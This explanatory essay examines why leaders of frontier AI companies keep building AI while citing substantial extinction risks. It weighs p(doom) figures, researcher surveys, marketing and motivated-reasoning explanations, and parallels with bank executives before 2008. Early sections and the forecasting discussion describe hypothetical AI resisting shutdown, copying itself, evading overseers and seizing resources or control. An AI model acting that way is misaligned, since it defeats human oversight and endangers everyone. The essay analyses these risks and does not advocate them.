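# Why technology leaders accept catastrophic tail risks they personally share

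## What do AI leaders say about the danger, and why is their conduct puzzling?

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time are called frontier AI companies. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), run by Sam Altman; Anthropic (the maker of Claude), run by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, co-founded by Demis Hassabis; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk. All four men have publicly warned that AI might end in catastrophe for humanity, and all four have kept building it. The catastrophe they have in mind is a tail risk, meaning an outcome that is less likely than not but so bad that it dominates the decision. It is also a shared downside, because it would harm them and their families along with everyone else.

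AI leaders' conduct is hard to explain because they share the risk. Much harmful business can be explained by externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than the decision-maker. The owner of a factory that pollutes a river can live upstream, but no one who builds AI would escape human extinction. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), puts the puzzle this way: "If everyone dies, they die too." On a simple view of self-interest, a person who takes the danger seriously should stop, or at least slow down a great deal.

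### How AI could cause a catastrophe

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that people can build a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking control of the world. He thinks they may do so soon, though he grants that the timing is much more open to debate than the possibility. Unless its developers align such a superintelligence, that is, give it goals that match human values, it may pursue quite different goals at human expense. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more resources, so a capable enough AI would have a reason to resist shutdown and take things that people need, whatever its final goal and even if it had no hatred of people.

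A program without a body can still act in the world by using the internet and by paying or persuading people to do physical work. In one scenario from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a rogue system copies itself, evades its overseers and then develops a biological weapon or cripples vital infrastructure. People might also use powerful AI to build such weapons on purpose. Many researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors faster than anyone can understand them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, warns that this process could lead to extinction. He regards the risk from current models as low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

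### What the leaders have said

On 30 May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement is unusually plain in naming extinction but gives no probability, so Hassabis's signature commits him to the view that the danger is serious, but not to any estimate of how likely it is.

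Altman has avoided numbers as well, though his tone has shifted. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived his remark from the same period that AI would most likely end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that by 30 July 2026 he was calling the odds of that outcome "very low" and declined to give a figure or even a range. Six weeks later, in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), he said that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and alluded to a pact with other companies to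 slow down.

Others do give numbers. The industry's nickname for such a number is p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. When an interviewer asked Amodei for his, he said "I really hate that term" but answered anyway, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In a June 2026 conversation with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, he argued that Anthropic's actions lower the probability more than they raise it, according to the summary accompanying *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Most of the public first heard of p(doom) that September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed with him and added his own estimate, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes in full.

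| Who | When | Number | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI | *Making Sense of the Death Race* |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | 10–25% | Something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | *Making Sense of the Death Race*; date from Häggström |
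| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | June 2026 | 10–25% | Civilisational collapse, in the summary's wording | *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* |
| Elon Musk | In press reports of September 2026 | 10–20% | "Doom", not further defined | Shontell |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within the next decade | Axios |

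Anthropic has since warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the legal document it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages examined in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), though many are ordinary, such as losing key staff.

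### Why the numbers cannot be lined up

The probabilities in the table are for different events, so we can't use them to rank who is most worried. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe for civilisation, and such a catastrophe is one way for things to go really, really badly. A person's probability for the narrower event can't be higher than their probability for the wider one, and it can be much lower. Amodei's 25% is consistent with a 20% chance of extinction or a 1% chance. The table therefore doesn't show whether he fears extinction more or less than Hubinger does.

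The estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger gave a decade, Legg counted from the arrival of human-level AI, and neither Amodei nor Musk attached a date. Other estimates depend on a condition. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. In the same talk, he gave a chance of maybe 20% that AI misalignment would disrupt his listeners' lives within a year, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. Wilkins (2026) reported both figures in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, and neither is directly comparable with Hubinger's.

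When these estimates are repeated, it becomes even less clear which event each one refers to. In the 2025 interview, Amodei was asked about the destruction of humanity and answered about things going badly, but newspapers have since printed his answer as his p(doom). Even Shendruk (2026), who argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such figures are unsupported by data, changes the time frame of Hubinger's estimate from a decade to "by 2030".

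The wording of a question can by itself change people's estimates of the risk. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the project AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10% (Fortune, 2026). The second figure should have been the lower one, because loss of control is only one of several routes to such an outcome.

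Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The figures are therefore poor measurements of the danger, but they are better evidence of what the speakers believe. If these leaders mean what they say, they do not consider the danger negligible.

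### How the numbers compare with risks that people accept elsewhere

Häggström compares Altman, who in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5, to an impatient taxi driver with a family in the back. A canal bridge begins to lift, and the driver proposes to jump the gap. Success would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, including the driver. Any sane family would refuse, even though the driver shares the risk. Häggström notes that in the AI case nobody knows the probability and far more is at stake, and that the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks these differences make restraint more urgent for Altman than for the driver. The comparison shows that sharing a risk with others does not prove it is wise to take it, though it is weakest on the benefit, since advanced AI might do vastly more good than saving five minutes.

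People usually weigh such a bet by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a new model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected death toll would be 8,000. Häggström takes that figure seriously but does not rest his case on it, because decision theorists still disagree about whether it is valid to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Their dispute matters less at the levels in the table. A 10% chance of extinction is not tiny, and it means 800 million expected deaths.

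The decision-maker's own share of that total is a tenth of one life. Almost all of the expected harm is therefore an externality, even though the danger is shared. But a 10% chance of one's own death is enormous by the standards of ordinary work. There are two things to explain: why the leaders accept the danger for themselves, and why they accept it on behalf of everyone else. An explanation of one may not explain the other. The rest of humanity has not agreed to take the risk. Häggström considers the rule of informed consent from medicine and finds that it does not transfer well, because giving every affected person a veto would block most large engineering projects. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue.

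According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. The low end of Amodei's range is ten thousand times higher, and it concerns the loss of civilisation rather than a bridge. One objection is that engineers work from measurements, whereas p(doom) is a hunch that may be much too high. The essay answers that the hunch may just as well be too low, and that the industry's inability to do better than hunches is a further reason for worry. A stronger defence of the AI companies is that doing without advanced AI would leave the world with all its other dangers, whereas a town loses little by doing without a bridge.

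The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this argument in 2023, as Häggström relates. Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue. He set his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from other threats. This threshold is very permissive, at two thousand times the bridge standard, and Hubinger's estimate of the risk is more than five times Aaronson's threshold.

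Häggström also warns about applying any such threshold to one product at a time. If Altman may run a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably run it again with GPT-6, and his rivals may do the same with each new Claude or Gemini. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power of *n*, which is about 49% for 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, the risk at each would have to be about 1 in 1,700.

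Independence is a strong assumption. If the danger depends mainly on one unknown fact, such as whether today's alignment methods would work on a superintelligence, the releases are either all safe or all unsafe, and the total risk is lower. The risk is also unlikely to be the same for each release, given Hubinger's view that current models carry little of it. Even so, a sensible limit has to cover the combined risk of every company's releases, which no single leader controls. Companies also make each decision with incomplete evidence. In 2023 OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" replicating on its own and gathering resources, wrote that "further research is needed", and released it.

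### The candidate explanations

When somebody acts recklessly, a natural guess is that he does not know the risk. Häggström rules this out, because the leaders have talked about the danger for years. He proposes four motives:

- If one company holds back, another will build the technology anyway. This is race logic.
- People within a company believe that humanity will fare better if they build superintelligence before their rivals do. The belief adds a saviour premium, an extra reason to go first.
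- A macho "we can handle it" culture leads companies to trust that they will solve alignment in time.
- Short-term company and market incentives reward moving fast.

Other candidates come from the writers on the Yudkowsky and Soares site, from research on founders and managers, and from the leaders' own remarks:

- The leaders do not fully believe their warnings, or they privately think the risk much smaller than the quoted numbers suggest.
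- Founders tend to be overconfident, or to believe that they have more influence over the outcome than they have, which psychologists call the illusion of control.
- Rivalry leads them to judge each choice by whether it puts them ahead of a competitor, and not by its own costs and benefits.
- People who found the danger unacceptable never started AI companies, so a selection effect left the field to those who could live with it.
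- The gamble pays for the person who takes it. Musk said in July 2025 that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", as Axios reported.

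## Do they mean the warnings, and how large do they think the risk is?

The simplest explanation for why leaders accept these risks is that they don't believe their own warnings. A chief executive who privately thinks the danger is close to zero would not see it as a reason to stop. The warnings might be a sales pitch. Leaders might also sincerely accept the danger in principle without really expecting it, or think it is real but very unlikely.

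### Are the warnings marketing?

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, lists commercial reasons for raising alarm about AI. Investors may reason that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Fear also brings easy publicity and helps a company argue that its rivals' AI is dangerous while its own is safe. Large companies can use it to win rules that burden their competitors, including developers who publish their models for anyone to use. Ng thinks alarmism can also develop without a plan. He has watched people make a mild statement about danger, receive attention and praise for it, and grow more alarmist. Some then keep going because they want to stay consistent with their earlier statements.

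AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, makes a political version of the argument. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI executives, who draw attention to a harm that has not happened yet, with tobacco companies, which met evidence of harm by asking for more research. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. European legislators were then negotiating the AI Act, and politicians were worried about discrimination and deepfakes. By September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the extinction warning and praising the voluntary rules American companies had designed. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the Act.

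That order of events fits Kayser-Bril's account, but it doesn't show that the executives intended the result or that their warnings caused it. He also notes that the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a catastrophe. This counts against his account as much as for it, because if frightening the public were reliably good business, other dangerous industries would probably have tried it.

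The warnings also predate the products. According to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, another essay on the Yudkowsky and Soares site, researchers with nothing to sell were giving such warnings years before today's AI companies existed. Before Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Soares told them that founding it would probably increase the danger. Altman published his blog post about the threat to humanity most of a year before OpenAI was founded. He had no chatbot to promote then, though he may have needed to win over donors. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that in 2015 a talented executive could raise tens of millions of dollars simply by sharing the concern of funders who took the end of the world seriously.

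Private correspondence is open to the same doubt. In a May 2015 email, now an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that almost certainly no one could. The email was private, but its recipient was a rich man who was known to share the fear.

Stronger evidence against the marketing theory comes from companies that could have marketed themselves the same way and didn't. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta went further. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone the warnings down, because he feared lawmakers would come to see companies like Zuckerberg's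 as dangerous. Zuckerberg evidently thought talk of catastrophe was bad for business.

A defender of the marketing theory could reply that alarm helps a young company that needs attention but hurts an established one facing regulators. If so, a company's leader should sound less alarmed as the company grows. Altman fits this pattern quite well. When he testified to Congress in 2023, he named privacy, children's safety and disinformation among his concerns and did not mention the threat he had described in 2015. But if alarm was a bid for favourable regulation, it would have been most useful at that hearing. Amodei fits less well, since he was still giving a figure of 25% in 2025, when Anthropic was already a large company.

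It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's recent warnings are sincere. When Hubinger said in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, the company was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people took his post for a public relations blunder and others for calculated fear marketing. Since observers disagree about whether the post helps or hurts the company, its commercial value is not obvious. The share prospectus is even less informative. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's, according to a count published with *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But a company that leaves out a risk invites lawsuits from its investors, so its lawyers have a reason to include everything.

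Ng concedes that any specific person's motives are hard to guess. A person can also profit from a warning they believe. The marketing theory resolves the puzzle only if the speakers think their own warnings are false, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the warnings can be useful to them.

### Do the leaders feel what they say?

In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between what people say in public, what they tell themselves in private, and what they actually expect to happen to them. Someone who looks both ways before crossing a road believes in traffic in the third sense. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many AI leaders have never believed in extinction in that sense.

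Their main evidence is Altman's remark about the end of the world and the great companies that would come first. They say it has what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood", meaning that it lacks the grief or horror the belief would normally bring. They guess that Altman had heard some arguments about AI and would have looked foolish to his friends if he had dismissed them. In their account, the dramatic prediction made him sound visionary, and the joke showed that he wasn't scared. They also cite Yudkowsky's 2006 observation that people who would be horrified to hear that a child has cancer can calmly discuss the death of every child, because they are responding to a description rather than the event.

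This is plausible but hard to test. Surgeons talk calmly about deaths they fully expect, and a person who has held a belief for fifteen years has had time to get used to it. Some people may also be calm because they don't regard the outcome as a loss. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI replaced us. For someone with those values, even a high p(doom) is no reason to stop.

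The argument can also fit almost any behaviour. Jokes about extinction can be taken as a sign that a leader doesn't feel the danger, while a grave tone may be an act. A choice that only a real expectation of disaster could explain would be better evidence, but choices are ambiguous too. Coxon left Anthropic. Hubinger insisted that "we really do earnestly believe" the warning, said that the company still has no plan for controlling superintelligence, and stayed in his job. Someone who truly expects disaster could reasonably leave to avoid taking part or stay to try to fix the problem from inside. The missing mood is therefore a reasonable explanation for one flippant sentence, but a much weaker theory of everyone who works on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves offer it as a guess about "at least some" of them.

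### Who thinks the risk is small, and why?

Some prominent people say openly that they expect no catastrophe. The lowest individual estimate listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is below 0.01%, from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The highest is 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

LeCun's central argument, made with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019, is that intelligence is separate from the wish to dominate. Animals evolved a drive to survive and compete, and machines have no such history. The usual reply is that almost any goal would give a capable machine reason to try to survive and compete. Much depends on whether engineers will build systems that pursue goals so single-mindedly, and whether they would notice in time.

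The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that expecting it to develop its own motives is a category error. He also complained that people who worry about AI can't say what evidence would prove them wrong. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI only processes data, and compared it to a microwave oven. In 2016 Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. He later made the narrower claim that nothing the field would be working on in the next year came close to posing such a risk. That claim is compatible with a high estimate of the long-run risk, and is similar to what Hubinger says about current models.

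*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many more arguments of this type. Some sceptics hold that superintelligence is hundreds of years away, others that nobody understands intelligence well enough to make predictions about it, or that present harms should be dealt with first. One sceptic points out that nobody wrote rules for aeroplanes before working out how to fly. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that safety methods may take just as long to develop as superintelligence, so waiting is like buying a fire extinguisher once the house is on fire. Their survey is a useful catalogue but not a neutral test of the arguments, because they sort the sceptics by the mistake each is supposed to have made, and Yampolskiy himself gave the 99.9% estimate.

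The argument that the danger is far off has weakened the most over time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The term roughly means a system that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If it arrives, the experts' median date is 2050.

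Sceptics also have a financial interest. Huang's company sells the chips, and Andreessen invests in the companies. Anyone who discounts the warnings because of money has the same reason to discount the sceptics' reassurance.

### What do researchers and forecasters estimate?

Surveys can show whether the leaders' estimates are unusual among people who know the technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 repeat of the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. As in 2022, they put different questions about extinction to random subsets of the researchers. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers on catastrophe given in May and June 2026 by a standing panel of experts, superforecasters (people with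 proven records of predicting events) and members of the public.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| 661 AI researchers | October 2023 | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | Grace and colleagues |
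| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Grace and colleagues, citing a forecasting tournament |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Grace and colleagues, citing the tournament |
| Panel of experts | May–June 2026 | By 2100, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |

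Individual answers vary widely around the medians. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of those 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 16.2%. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40% to 60% band when organisers put a very similar question to the self-selected audience of an event at Harvard.

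Many AI researchers share Amodei's mixture of hope and alarm. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Very few of these researchers have a share sale to promote, so commercial motives aren't needed to explain the leaders' estimates, though they might be needed to explain why the leaders publicise them.

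O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) raise a serious objection to surveys of this kind in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In the summer of 2024, their own survey asked 4,260 AI researchers an open question about the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

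These results don't directly contradict the medians, since a person can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news. But it would be odd to really expect a one-in-twenty chance that everyone will die or lose control of their future and be more troubled by something else. The two samples may differ, given that fewer than one in twelve of the people O'Donovan and colleagues contacted replied. Or many researchers may give a number when surveyed and not think about it again. That would be the missing mood on a large scale, and it would suggest that the leaders' calm is common across the profession rather than peculiar to people who run companies.

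The panel's median expert thought a catastrophe about five times as likely if progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Frontier companies are trying to bring about something very like the rapid scenario, so a leader who expects to succeed can't take comfort in the 2% figure, which applies to a world in which he fails.

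### Why do sceptics and worriers stay so far apart?

If one side had overlooked something, a long discussion should bring the estimates together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes such a discussion, held in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with eleven worried experts. Staff of the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the experts. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

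The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worrier's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive, with both groups putting the chance at about 90% by 2100. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether independent testers would discover that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of it.

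The two groups disagreed more about what would happen after powerful AI arrives. The worriers expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Worriers reasoned from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close, with medians of 30% and 40% for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI.

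The study was small, and its participants were not a random sample of either camp. Track records haven't settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. A leader can therefore hold a very low estimate or a high one without ignoring an established result, which makes it quite believable that he sincerely holds whichever number he states.

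### The risk from AI and the risk from one's own company

All these surveys are about AI as a whole, but a company's leader has to decide what one company should do. For that decision, the leader needs to estimate how much the chance of catastrophe would change if the company stopped.

Suppose a leader puts the risk that everyone dies at 20% if he carries on and 19% if he stops. By carrying on, he adds one percentage point to the risk, or 80 million expected deaths. If he instead thinks the risk would be 21% if he stopped, then by his own estimates stopping would add 80 million expected deaths, and he should continue even though his p(doom) is alarming. Amodei makes this kind of argument when he claims that Anthropic lowers the overall risk. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes a bleaker case, an engineer who expects everyone to die but thinks his own work barely affects the odds.

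Two leaders can therefore agree on p(doom) and disagree completely about whether to build, or the reverse. The difference one company makes to the risk is much harder to check than the total risk, because checking it requires guessing what every other company would do. Estimates of the total already range from nearly zero to nearly one, so anyone could easily believe that their company raises or lowers it by a percentage point.

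### Does the work shape the belief?

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in a 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, that people who want to believe something look for reasons that would satisfy a neutral observer, rather than ignoring the evidence, and believe it only if they find enough of them. In one of her experiments, people read an article linking caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who weren't at risk, coffee drinking made no such difference. The Forecasting Research Institute raised motivated reasoning as one possible reason why the sceptics and worriers of 2023 changed their views so little.

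The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole treat belief as something people value for comfort and motivation as well as accuracy. Comforting beliefs lead to worse decisions, but when a danger is shared and one person's choices barely change the outcome, a false belief does that person almost no harm and still provides comfort. The argument applies better to one of a company's thousands of engineers than to its chief executive, whose choices affect the outcome more.

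Altman came to rate the danger much lower as OpenAI grew, which fits the idea that work shapes belief. But he may also have learned something from eleven years of watching how the models behave, or have become more careful about what he says in public. His original belief can't have come from his work at OpenAI, because he described the danger before he founded the company.

Amodei's figure hardly moved between 2023 and 2026, while his company grew enormously. This doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, which would tend to distort whichever belief is easiest to change, and that may not be the overall risk estimate. Keeping a high p(doom) and becoming convinced that one's own company is reducing it is more comfortable than lowering the estimate, and harder to refute. Yudkowsky and Soares notice something similar in the argument that China will build superintelligence first if American companies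 don't. They say OpenAI's founders didn't give this reason at the beginning, and suspect it now serves to justify a choice already made. Incentives can also keep the estimate high for someone who has built a career on warning about AI, which is Ng's point about praise and consistency.

### Which leaders does a low estimate explain?

A low estimate of the risk can explain why leaders accept the danger to themselves, but it justifies the danger to others only when combined with large expected benefits. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly over the period, is a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000, or roughly half an average American's chance of dying on the road. A leader needs no special psychology to accept that personal risk. Across the world's population, the same estimate implies 30 million expected deaths, and even LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% implies 800,000.

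Huang, Zuckerberg and Andreessen expect large benefits, so if they mean what they say, their conduct needs no further explanation. The same is now true of Altman if the "very low" odds he gives mean something like the superforecasters' figure, but a low estimate can't explain why he co-founded OpenAI when he thought the threat so grave. Hassabis has given no estimate that would settle his case. Amodei and Musk have given ranges that start at 10%, so a low estimate can explain their conduct only if they don't believe those numbers, and nobody has produced good evidence that they don't.

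## Does sharing a danger usually stop people from taking it?

The leaders' conduct seems puzzling because people often avoid dangers that would hurt them too. A driver slows down on ice partly because a crash could hurt him. But a shared danger deters a selfish person only in proportion to the harm he would suffer himself.

### How much of the harm would a selfish person count?

Economists value small risks of death by what people will pay to avoid them, or by how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 for a job that will probably kill one of them, together they accept $10 million for one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and $10 million is a reasonable round figure for the United States.

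Suppose a decision adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, and each life is valued at $10 million. The expected cost to the person making the decision is $10,000. The expected cost to everyone together is 8 million deaths, or $80 trillion. A perfectly selfish person would go ahead for any personal gain above $10,000. He would ignore all but one part in 8 billion of the harm, even though the catastrophe would kill him too.

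Wealth and love of family change this less than one might expect. If a billionaire valued his own safety a thousand times as highly as an ordinary worker does, and cared about nine relatives as much as himself, the same decision would cost him $100 million. That is still only 1/800,000 of the total, and it is small compared with the fortune a founder can make from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

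This arithmetic works only for small risks, where people demand about ten times as much money to accept ten times the risk. For larger risks, the price they demand rises faster than the risk, and beyond some point no sum is enough. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would probably refuse $5 million for a 1-in-2 chance, and almost nobody would take $10 million for certain death, because they wouldn't be alive to spend it.

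The $80 trillion figure has a different flaw, which is that it adds up 8 billion separate deaths and leaves out losses that occur only if everyone dies, such as all future generations. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 million billion people could yet live on Earth. Counting them raises the expected number of lives lost from a one-in-a-million extinction risk from 8,000 to 10 billion. Häggström leaves future people out of his own case because he thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act.

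A 10% risk of dying should therefore deter a selfish leader much more than the simple arithmetic implies. He would want far more than $1 million to accept it, although he might count extra years of life among the gains if he expects AI to stop ageing. But his own decision may add much less than 10% to the total risk, which would make his choice closer to the 1-in-1,000 case. In some formal models of a race, the shared loss has no effect on the decision.

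### Did bank chiefs with more to lose take less risk?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many bank CEOs had a lot of their own money invested in the banks they ran. If personal exposure makes people careful, the banks whose CEOs had the most at stake should have fared better in the crisis.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this on 95 large American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in his bank worth about eight times his annual pay. Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared how much money each chief executive stood to gain from a 1% rise in the share price with the bank's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for the bank's size, earlier returns and other differences.

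Banks whose chiefs had more at stake did worse. Where the chief's stake was larger by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the stakes varied, share returns were on average 9.6 percentage points lower. Return on equity, which is profit as a share of the owners' capital, was 10.5 points lower. The link between stakes and returns remained when Fahlenbrach and Stulz left out the investment banks, but they found no significant link with share returns when they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars. So the evidence that large stakes did harm is fairly weak, but there is no sign that they protected the banks.

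The chief executives also bore the losses. More than three-quarters reported selling no shares during the crisis, and a search found no contracts insuring them against a fall in the share price. Their average loss on their shares was $31.5 million, and the median was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives probably thought the risks were good for shareholders and for themselves, and did not expect them to turn out badly.

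An executive who loses a fortune when a company fails may already have taken a larger one out of it. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, studied the top five executives at each of two failed banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. The two chief executives each lost more than $900 million on paper. But between 2000 and 2008, the Bear Stearns team took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman team about $1 billion. Their holdings at the start of 2000 had been worth roughly $800 million and $600 million, so both teams came out well ahead, while investors who held the shares throughout lost most of their money. The executives also kept the bonuses they had earned on record profits, even after those profits vanished.

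Bhagat and Bolton (2011) use "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis" for the broader claim that pay encouraged bankers to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. Bebchuk and colleagues make a more careful claim. They accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since otherwise they would have sold everything, and that failing to recognise the risk might by itself explain their decisions. But a person who collects rewards every year also has a reason to accept a higher chance of disaster at an unknown later date. Losing heavily in that disaster doesn't prove he had no such reason.

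If Fahlenbrach and Stulz are right, the bankers failed to see the danger, which makes them a poor match for AI leaders who publicly discuss the risks they are taking. The executives whom Bebchuk and colleagues describe are a better match, but someone who sold Lehman shares in 2006 still had the money after the bank failed, whereas nobody would keep anything after human extinction. An AI leader can still enjoy wealth and status for years beforehand, and *Making Sense of the Death Race* considers the cynical view that people in the industry "might as well get rich before they die". Yudkowsky and Soares think this view is partly true but exaggerates how much such calculations drive people's conduct.

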